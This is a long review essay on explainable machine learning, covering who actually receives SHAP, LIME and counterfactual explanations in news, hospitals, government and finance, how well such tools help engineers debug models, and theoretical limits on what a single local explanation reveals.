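News organisations are a different kind of test, because they have many readers and usually little at stake in any one recommendation. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Jasmin Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the LA Times. Seven of the nine personalised their news. None explicitly said it used an explanation algorithm for any purpose.

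Engineers mostly debugged by hand. One team picked a few users and checked what the model recommended to them, and another looked at a user's past behaviour and at the most similar users. When asked about feature attribution, one interviewee guessed that colleagues "probably use everything". Three organisations had dashboards that helped editors monitor the recommendations, spot bad pairings of articles and see why an article had done worse than they expected.

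Readers got much less explanation. One organisation showed them generic labels, such as a note that a recommendation was based on their area, and a few teams were open to doing more. Two organisations rejected explanations for readers, one because it doubted they would be commercially worth the effort and the other because it did not personalise and so saw little to explain. An engineer at another organisation recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year.

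Another interviewee described newsrooms' fear of complaints and summed up the attitude as "don't poke the bear". The 2020 interviewees did not report this motive, and unlike the technical obstacles they named, it would remain however much the software improved.

Kareem and colleagues conclude that explanation tools mainly support internal debugging, as the 2020 study found. Their interviews only partly support this. The organisations kept explanatory material in-house, but they produced it mostly with dashboards and manual checks rather than tools such as SHAP or LIME. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders receive little of this material, but rather poor evidence that engineers depend on those tools.

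### Clinicians and public officials

In hospitals, the intended reader of an explanation is usually a doctor or nurse. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies published between 2020 and 2024. In nine of them, health professionals wanted explanations to validate the model's output. For instance, dietitians using a system that predicts malnutrition looked at the factors behind a score when they doubted it. This checks one patient's case, and the person doing it cannot repair the model.

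The review can't establish that clinicians outnumber engineers as users, because Van Dort and colleagues included only studies of health professionals' views. Most of the systems were also prototypes or awaiting introduction, and only four studies covered systems already in use. Clinicians' opinions of a prototype suggest how they might use it, but they are much weaker evidence of what hospitals do now.

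Clinicians often struggled with the same outputs that engineers use. Participants in four studies had difficulty with SHAP plots or values. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023), one of the 16 studies, followed the design of a system at a Zurich hospital that predicts a dangerous complication after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, then held a focus group and 11 interviews with clinicians and developers. Only four developers worked on the project, so the study has little evidence for comparing developers with clinicians.

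The developers added Shapley values to show clinicians what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the score made sense for the patient in front of them. One doctor said of the values, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician". The same doctor asked whether giving a certain drug would lower the risk. The model could not be used to predict the drug's effect because it had learned only correlations. For example, changing the creatinine value on the screen might lower the predicted risk without making the patient any safer.

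Some people outside engineering do run the tools themselves. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who were also researchers, and 12 policy researchers who were studying models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. But the team had picked people who regularly used explanation methods, so the interviews don't show that such users are common.

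They also had limited knowledge of how the explanations were produced and how accurate they were. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any other explanation method worked. Twenty-four disliked having no indication of how accurate an explanation was. One said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation". Twenty-one were unhappy with how little the tools showed about groups of cases.

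Patients barely appear in this research. Staff in three of the hospital studies thought explanations could help them discuss risks with patients. In the malnutrition study, where the system was already in use, dietitians said they did not mention the score to patients and that their conversations with patients had not changed. Van Dort and colleagues note that none of the 16 studies mentioned the system's regulatory status, so the review has no evidence on whether explanations reached a medical regulator.

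The evidence from government is more limited, but it also concerns people other than engineers. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) covers 11 projects. In ten of them, the systems' intended users were policy-makers or social workers with little or no technical expertise, but this does not show that any of them received a post-hoc explanation.

*Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation* (2024) reports on discussions with public servants about software that would sort and summarise contributions from citizens. The public servants wanted suppliers to explain how the system had filtered and classified the material, so that they could understand it and explain the results to their superiors. They accepted that outsiders needed explanations too, but would not open the code completely, because this might raise costs and put suppliers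 off.

Releasing code is a much bigger step than explaining a result, so this reluctance doesn't prove that citizens would get no explanation. It does show that officials were expected to explain results to their superiors rather than to the citizens whose contributions the software had sorted. A superior who can question an official is a forum in Bovens's sense, but an internal one.

### Finance professionals and their regulators

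Practitioners in finance name an outside body as a reason for having explanations more often than those in other fields. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people at banks, AI vendors, consultancies and an electronic money issuer between April and November 2025. They asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before the other criteria mattered.

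A manager at one vendor said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A participant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system would not get approval without it. These statements are compatible with the 8.8% in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, because the survey's respondents chose the goals of an explanation, whereas the finance professionals ranked what matters when deploying an AI system. A bank can put compliance first and meet much of it with documents, tests and simpler models. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024) reports a similar view from interviews with 71 people at ten private organisations. They expected explanation methods to provide only information about the model, but tended to see transparency as covering more than that.

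Producing an explanation for a regulator also doesn't mean that the regulator uses it. The abstract of *Trade-offs in Financial AI* lists regulators among the interviewees, but the appendix shows that both were internal regulators, one at an AI vendor and one at the electronic money issuer. No outside supervisor described receiving a SHAP plot or acting on one. The sample is mostly European, and Evite and colleagues acknowledge that Europe's stricter rules may have made explanations seem more important than they would elsewhere.

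An account from one participant in a less strictly regulated market shows why those rules matter. The participant said that supervisors in a more mature market would be asking how the model worked, but that in their own market, "I don't really get the questions". The technology is available in both places, so the difference is whether someone with authority asks how the model works.

Inside the firms, explanations still needed considerable work before colleagues could use them. One developer showed SHAP plots to a business team that was used to the coefficients of simple statistical models, and the team did not understand the plots. The developer then sorted the effects by hand into plain categories, such as inputs that raised the score steadily and inputs that lowered it. Another participant described using language models to put Shapley values into words, and a third stressed that people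 had to keep checking the results manually.

The level of detail also depended on the recipient. In one participant's scheme, an end user would see a short reason, such as "no, because your balance is too low", and developers and auditors a more technical account of the earlier steps. The short reason would not be enough for someone who wanted to contest the decision.

### Where the pattern still holds

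Later evidence supports one of the 2020 finding's two claims better than the other. The claim that explanations rarely reach affected people has held up fairly well. Interviewers heard about plans, generic labels for news readers and short reasons for end users, but documented no organisation that routinely gave feature attributions or counterfactuals to the people it made decisions about. The main weakness of these studies, as of the first one, is that they relied on the people who build, buy or use the systems.

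Whether the usual recipient is an engineer depends much more on the sector. The claim fits manufacturing well. It is weaker in hospitals, where developers design explanations for clinicians, and probably in government, where the intended users are officials. However, few of these studies show the tools in regular use. Finance is the most serious exception, because people there say they produce explanations with a regulator in mind. Interviews with the firms' own staff can't show whether the regulator reads these explanations.

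## Why do these tools suit debugging, and how well do they work for it?

Engineers can test what an explanation suggests, so even a misleading one may be useful to them. A loan applicant usually can't test an explanation of the lender's decision, and a regulator can do so only with the lender's help.

### The engineer's advantages

Engineers have access to the model and its data, which helps them find shortcuts like the cheek-raise detector's. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy figures can miss these shortcuts because test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. An explanation can help reveal them, but sometimes only to someone who can also look at the training data. For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on pictures in which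 an artificial patch indicated a sheep, and the model learned to look for the patch. When they made a heatmap of a test picture that the model had got wrong, it could not reveal the patch because that picture didn't have one.

Engineers can also run an explanation method as often as they like. In the lending example, SHAP gave −30 for the applicant's low income when the reference group was all applicants. To see how much this figure depends on the other applicants, an engineer can use a reference group in which everyone has a high income, and the figure becomes 40 × (0 − 1) = −40. The applicant gets only one figure. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes this repeated use as a closed loop. The developer runs the method, forms a hypothesis about what is broken, and runs the method again with settings that test it.

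Engineers' biggest advantage is probably that they can change the data and retrain the model. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the wrong input can delete that input, train a new model and compare the two. This tests the suspicion without assuming the explanation was right. To do the same, an outsider would need the training data, the code and enough computing power. Even then, the retrained model would not be the one that made the disputed decision, which matters a great deal to an applicant but hardly at all to an engineer who wants a better model.

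Finally, mistakes matter less in debugging. A false lead may waste an engineer's afternoon, but a regulator who accuses a lender of discrimination on the same evidence may lose a case. Günther and colleagues call debugging a "benign" application. Engineers also have no reason to mislead themselves, while an organisation may have reasons to mislead a regulator.

### One debugging cycle

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, describe in detail a fault in an early version of their model, which predicts whether a student using tutoring software will answer the next exercise correctly. Two of the model's 13 inputs measure difficulty as the share of students' answers that were correct, one for the same problem and the other for any problem on the same skill. In the early version, the researchers calculated these shares for each training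 example from all the other examples, so that the inputs would not give away the example's own answer.

The input still revealed the answer. Suppose students got 70 out of 100 answers on a skill right. For each right answer, 69 of the other 99 are right, so the input is 69/99, or 0.697. For each wrong answer, 70 of the other 99 are right, so the input is 0.707. A model built from decision trees can learn that 0.697 means right and 0.707 means wrong, and then predict every training example on that skill correctly. For new students the input is 0.70 whether they answer correctly or not, so it no longer reveals the answer.

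The symptoms were easy to see. Skill difficulty accounted for 36% of the total SHAP importance, and the model's performance on test data fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Padi and colleagues also checked the explanations themselves. If SHAP's ranking is right, removing the top inputs and retraining should lower the model's performance more than removing the same number at random. The check failed, which led them to the fault. They then divided the training examples into five groups and calculated each example's difficulty from the other four groups only. After this change, the check passed.

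| Step | What happened here | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Odd attribution | One input had 36% of the total importance | Totals over many cases, not just one explanation |
| Hypothesis | The input gives away the answer | Knowledge of how the engineers calculated the input |
| Test | Remove the top inputs, retrain, and compare with random removal | The training data and code |
| Repair | Recalculate the input and retrain | Control of the system |

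An outsider could take the first two steps if the organisation disclosed enough. The test requires the organisation to hand over its data and code or run the test itself. No outsider can make the repair, although a regulator may be able to order one.

SHAP deserves only part of the credit for this success. Padi and colleagues say that the failed check detected the fault. When they repeated the removal test on the repaired model, two older ways of ranking inputs did about as well as SHAP. They also found a second leak without SHAP, by measuring how well each input predicted the answer by itself. One dataset listed an exercise involving several skills as several rows with the same answer, so a student's recent accuracy could include the answer the model was meant to predict. Only 283,105 of the 459,208 rows were distinct. Recent accuracy scored 0.965 on the repeated rows, against 0.674 on the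 first copies.

### Faults that researchers planted

A success story like this doesn't show how often explanations miss a fault. To measure that, researchers need models with faults they have planted themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested feature attribution methods on them, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw each model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale.

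| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | How testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds, with every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background | Unsure, with median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods shown |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
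| Some of the model's learned numbers reset at random | Several methods hardly changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Images unlike those in the training data | Often similar to the heatmaps of a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

Heatmaps clearly helped with only one of the four faults, a model's reliance on the background, and how well they did there depends on what they are compared with. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with the one they would expect from such a model. When they allowed for how each method usually treats a background with no animal in it, similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Against a stricter standard, which put all the importance on the background and none on the animal, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.1.

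The testers may have relied on predictions partly because of the task. People who know dogs can see for themselves that a model has named the wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might behave differently in a field they know nothing about.

In that experiment, the researchers knew which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues considered an engineer who doesn't know. Their example is a model that seems to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs to train models to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

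The heatmaps picked out the tag reasonably well when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. The blur was hard to detect even when they knew about it. They concluded that none of the methods gave a reliable warning when they examined only images without the planted signal, as an unsuspecting engineer might.

The results are less clear-cut than that last conclusion suggests. On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced fairly different heatmaps for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But this difference is of little use to an engineer who has only the faulty model, and it doesn't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown patterns of this kind, so the question is not settled.

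False alarms are a more serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound model relied on it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate models for deployment on a scale of 1 to 5. Among people not warned about misleading signals, the groups with explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, and the group without them gave it 4. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among those warned, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how far a model depends on a concept the user specifies, so people can use it to test a suspicion but are unlikely to get one from it.

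A newer experiment suggests the false alarms are a more serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three sets of models to tell cats from dogs. For the first set, they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful shortcut. For the second, they put it on half of each, which made it useless. The third set never saw the watermark in training. The first set did use the shortcut, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on the same scale as before, when the watermark stopped being informative.

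The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. The five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, however Clark and colleagues had trained the model. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the model had learned from an informative or a useless watermark explained only 2% to 3%. An ordinary edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures.

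This casts doubt on one of the best-known successes of explanation. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that heatmaps had exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps may have highlighted the watermark only because it stood out. The cheek-raise detector's heatmaps could have highlighted the mouth for the same reason. These results come from image models, with the methods at default settings, so they don't show that SHAP makes the same mistake with a table of loan data.

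### How data scientists read the output

Even an accurate explanation helps only if the engineer interprets it correctly. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used an interpretable model with similar charts. The researchers had included six common problems, most of them in the data. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of these, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

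One of the problems imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The two agreed because the model had learned the jump from the same corrupted data that the test used. SHAP described the model correctly, but the participant took this as evidence that the data were also correct.

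Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on charts of individual predictions, and about two-thirds thought the model was ready to deploy. For some participants, the researchers sabotaged the charts to show the least important inputs as the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but rated it just as ready for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning were more cautious. Those who used the interpretable model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, but they too missed problems, so post-hoc methods are not the only cause of over-trust.

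Explanations can make people's understanding worse. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static explanation charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those with no such tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers argue that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a neat chart supplies one quickly.

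Experience helps people use these tools, but not in every respect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP. Novices tended to treat its output as the truth. Experts used it to check ideas they already had, which seems the better habit, but several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two recognised that such oddities could help them find a fault. Novices scored slightly higher on questions about the output, 81% to 74%, though the groups were small and nobody in the study was over 30. Harmanpreet Kaur worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

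The habits they describe do fit the survey in *Position*, where 52.9% of respondents had chosen an explanation method because it was easy to use or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because it was backed by rigorous research.

None of these experiments asked anyone to repair a model, so they can't show whether explanations make repairs faster or better. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a collection of deliberately faulty models to measure this. Rachum and colleagues now propose such a test for systems that learn by trial and error, with an AI coding agent making the repairs. In one planned fault, a sensor in a data centre's cooling system reads 5°C too high. Each explanation method will be scored by how well the repaired system works compared with one repaired without any explanation method. The researchers have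 not yet published results, but they cite recent work in which tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI agent investigate a model.

### Why a useful hint can be poor proof

An explanation can be worth having as a source of hypotheses and still be far too weak to prove one. The difference depends on how often the same explanation would appear if the hypothesis were false. Let *R* be the hypothesis that a model relies on a watermark, and *E* the observation that a heatmap highlights it. Bayes' rule gives

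$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\text{not } R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that the model relies on the watermark after someone has seen the heatmap, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. In the cat and dog experiment, the heatmaps highlighted the watermark almost regardless of what the model had learned. The middle fraction is therefore close to 1, so seeing the heatmap should hardly change the odds.

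Altering the image gives much stronger evidence. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used this test, not the heatmaps, to establish which models were faulty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the planted signal to an image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time. By those definitions, a switch is at least 8.5 times as likely with a faulty model as with a sound one.

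The heatmap may still give somebody the idea of testing the watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found that the watermark was more common in one class of pictures, and this follow-up made the bright patch good evidence of a flaw in the data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tries to make heatmaps more rigorous. Most analyses look at one image at a time, so it divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between three trained models. Again, only someone who has several versions of the model can do this.

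Adding a tag to an image, by contrast, requires only the ability to run the model. An outside auditor who can run it could do this without seeing the training data, but would first need a reason to suspect the tag. A patient or loan applicant who receives only the explanation cannot test what it suggests.

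## How much can one explanation reveal about a complex model?

Someone who receives an explanation but can't test it has to work out what follows from the explanation alone. In August 2025, Günther and colleagues released *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper that treats this as a mathematical question. They later changed the title to their main conclusion, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

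Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had made a similar argument before. Jessica Hullman's *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a talk in which von Luxburg argued that explanation methods have useful guarantees for simple models, where people hardly need explanations, but not for large neural networks. The 2025 paper supports that argument with proofs about several popular methods.

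### Ruling out candidate models

An outsider who learns of a decision can imagine many models that would have made it. Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how far it narrows these down. They start with a set 𝓕 of candidate models, which represents what the recipient already knows about the kind of model in use. For a real model *f* and a case *x*₀, they define two smaller sets:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

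$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The first set contains every candidate that gives this case the same prediction as the real model. The second set contains only the candidates that also give it the same explanation, written ℰ.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example also records which of two districts each applicant lives in. Two districts, two income levels and two kinds of repayment record make eight kinds of applicant. A decision rule approves or refuses each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The refused applicant, who has a low income and a poor record, can rule out half of them, leaving 128. The lender then says that the applicant would have been approved with a high income. This fixes the decision for a second kind of applicant and leaves 64 possible rules.

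The lender's actual rule, which ignores the district, is one of the 64. Another treats everyone in the applicant's district exactly as the actual rule does but refuses everyone from the other district. Both rules give this applicant the same decision and the same counterfactual. With 20 yes-or-no facts on file, there would be about a million kinds of applicant, and the counterfactual would still show the decision for only one kind besides this applicant's own.

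Counting fails when inputs can take any value, because the number of candidates is then infinite. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. Draw *n* cases at random and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set that matches these meaningless labels best, and average the quality of the match over many draws and flips:

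$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

Here σᵢ is the coin flip for case *i*, and "sup" selects the best match. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a set has high complexity if it can fit random labels well.

In the lending example, the sample has one applicant of each kind, with approval written as +1 and refusal as −1. However the eight coin flips land, one of the 256 rules matches them all, so the complexity is 1. The applicant's refusal fixes one of the eight decisions. A fixed decision matches its coin flip half the time, so it adds nothing on average and the complexity falls to 7/8. The counterfactual fixes another decision and lowers the complexity to 6/8.

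An explanation is informative, by this definition, if the second set is less complex than the first:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

The counterfactual passes this test, but an explanation that only repeats the prediction fails it, even though it is perfectly faithful. A plausible story that someone wrote without looking at the model also fails, because it rules out no candidates. Ruling out a few odd candidates isn't enough either if the remaining ones can fit noise just as well.

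### Which explanations narrow the field

The counterfactual passed because it covered one of eight kinds of applicant, which is a large share. Günther and colleagues mostly study inputs that vary continuously, such as an income that can be any amount. A random sample of such inputs will practically never include the exact combination of facts in the counterfactual. A flexible enough candidate model can match the real model at that one point and give any output elsewhere, so the complexity stays the same.

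They also cover gradient explanations and anchors. A gradient explanation gives how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each input from the applicant's values. An anchor is a rule such as "income below £20,000 and at least two missed payments", together with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
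|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slopes that change gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual found by a nearby search | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | A tree of limited depth |
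| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | – | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

(A differentiable function is one with a well-defined slope everywhere.)

The proof is fairly simple for gradients. One can bend a candidate that fits the coin flips in a tiny area around the applicant until its slope there matches the explanation. None of the sampled cases falls in that area, so the candidate still fits the coin flips just as well.

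The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the data. With ten inputs, it produces ten figures from 1,023 unknown averages, so a great many combinations of averages give the same ten figures. The figures also depend only on the overall average and on the model's output for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough decision tree can sort everyone else in a sample into tiny compartments that contain no such people, and can fit any labels there.

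Günther and colleagues assume that SHAP's calculations are exact, so calculation errors don't explain the problem. They also prove their result for models that add up a separate function of each input, as the lender's rule does. SHAP recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly, but its figures are still uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily complicated.

Explanations that remain informative even for very flexible models make a claim about a whole region. If a counterfactual is certain to be the nearest case with a different decision, everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. Ordinary counterfactual software doesn't guarantee this, because its search near the applicant can miss a closer case. An anchor without exceptions similarly establishes that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. When the model could be any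 differentiable function whose slope stays below some limit, a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that the slope changes only gradually within a stated distance of the applicant, but not otherwise.

Passing the test still gives a regulator little assurance. The guarantee covers only people similar to this applicant, so the model could still be using the rule that refuses everyone in the other district.

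### Do trained models resemble the worst cases?

The negative results cover even models that nobody would train. Across all differentiable functions, neither the prediction itself nor a list of a million predictions is informative by this measure, because such a function can change sharply enough to give the next applicant any output. Machine learning is useful because trained models tend to change more gradually than that.

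Real credit files also differ from the continuous inputs in the proofs because thousands of applicants may have the same employment status or number of missed payments. The proof for SHAP needs a flexible tree to avoid everyone who shares a value with the applicant, which is much harder when most of the population does. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to such files, but that doesn't show that SHAP reveals a lot in these cases.

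Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the cases between their extremes matter. They cite research showing that accurate image classifiers can have slopes that change only gradually, so gradients count as informative for those models. But the definition only separates informative explanations from uninformative ones, without measuring how informative they are. A gradient and a prediction together reveal a linear model completely. They reveal less as the model is allowed to curve more sharply, and nobody can yet say at what point the gradient stops being useful in practice.

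How much an explanation reveals also depends on who receives it. An engineer who limited a tree to four levels can rule out every deeper tree before looking at any explanation, but the applicant can't. The same SHAP figures can therefore be informative to the engineer but not to the applicant. Günther and colleagues stress that their negative results apply to well-meaning developers debugging their own models as well as to organisations that manipulate explanations. That is true of a developer who knows of no limit on the model's complexity, but most developers know how they built their model.

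*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measures how much explanations help an auditor who does have such knowledge. The auditor wants to know whether a hidden model ever changes its prediction when one particular input changes, and can submit made-up cases to find out. For a linear model, one nearest counterfactual, the most similar case that gets the other decision, is enough. It changes each input in proportion to that input's weight, so an input the model doesn't use stays the same.

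For decision trees, the explanation was the list of conditions that led to the prediction. One tree for predicting credit default, limited to 15 levels, had 1,030 nodes, of which 20 used the person's sex. With these explanations, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. In the worst case, the auditor might have had to explore the entire tree. The saving was much smaller on a forestry dataset, where random testing needed between 9 and 17 queries and the auditor needed 2.

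These reductions are large, but they depend on conditions an applicant doesn't have. The auditor knew that the model was a single tree, could choose which cases to submit, and received truthful answers. The explanations also disclosed part of the tree, which SHAP figures don't. The experiment is evidence that typical explanations can be far more useful than worst-case theory suggests, provided the recipient can ask for several and knows what kind of model produced them.

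### Questions that an explanation can settle

A recipient may want the answer to only one question, which requires much less than a description of the model. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to a statistic, such as an average, and argue that researchers must work out which intuitive questions each explanation answers. By that standard, the counterfactual in the lending example is valuable because it answers one question, even though it doesn't show how the model treats the other district.

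Feature attributions can fail even on a narrow question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for moderately flexible models, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result applies to methods whose scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

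Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, and incomes are spread evenly from zero to £100,000. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 40, and the average score is 50. Because income is the only input, SHAP must attribute the whole gap of −10 to income.

| Model | Score at £40,000 | Average score | SHAP for income | Score at £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per £1,000 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 50 |
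| 80 minus one point per £1,000 up to £60,000, then 50 for everyone above | 40 | 50 | −10 | 30 |

Earning £10,000 more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. The SHAP figure is the same for both, so anyone who relies on it alone must predict the same effect for both and will be wrong about one. The second model is peculiar, but real models can contain local reversals, and the applicant cannot tell whether theirs does.

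A gradient does distinguish the two models, because it is positive in the first and negative in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that gradients can show the effect of a very small change. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, the gradient would still be uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, so the definition is too strict for someone who only needs to know the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly, which here means entering £50,000 and reading the score.

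SHAP can also prove that a model uses an input, but it can't prove that the model ignores one. If a model ignores district, revealing the district never changes the average score, so an exact figure from the interventional version of SHAP is zero, and any other figure proves that the model uses district. If the rule in the two-district example gives everyone from the other district a score of zero, and half the reference group lives there, with the same mix of incomes and records, the applicant's SHAP figure for district is +22.5. This shows that the model uses district, which the counterfactual did not show.

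But that figure doesn't establish that the input affected this applicant's result. If the lender considered age only in the other district, the applicant could still get a non-zero figure for age. Amoukou and Brunel argue more generally in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP and LIME can't reliably identify the inputs that matter locally, even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are unrelated to each other.

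A SHAP value of zero also doesn't show that a model ignores an input. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that clearly uses an input whose SHAP value is zero for every case in the real data. This can happen because SHAP mixes values from different people and so runs the model on combinations that never occur. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out the input's effect on real people.

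Overlapping inputs also make a model harder to explain. If income and rent carry much the same information, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models, and order every pair of inputs. Averaging over many models gives overlapping inputs equal credit, but no longer ranks them against each other.

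Some researchers have responded by changing what explanation methods produce. *Prospector Heads* (2024) proposes scores that don't have to add up to the prediction, partly so that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply. This removes one proof of failure, but users still need evidence that the new scores answer their question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives scores to groups of inputs. Its theorems show that scores for single inputs can fail on extremely simple functions if those inputs are correlated. This result is compatible with the work of Günther and colleagues, because an explanation can rule out some candidate models and still describe the real one poorly.

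### What an auditor could demand

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for audits, regulation and high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer attests that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. An auditor could therefore ask for a documented limit on the model, such as the maximum depth of its trees, to learn some of what the engineer already knows about it. The limit would have to be tight enough to keep the whole model simple, since a sum of hundreds of shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree.

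The auditor could also demand an explanation that holds across a stated region, such as "nobody within this distance of the applicant would be approved". Bassan and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that even highly simplified versions of some explanations with such guarantees are NP-hard to compute for a single case, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. But they found fast methods for computing global explanations for several types of model.

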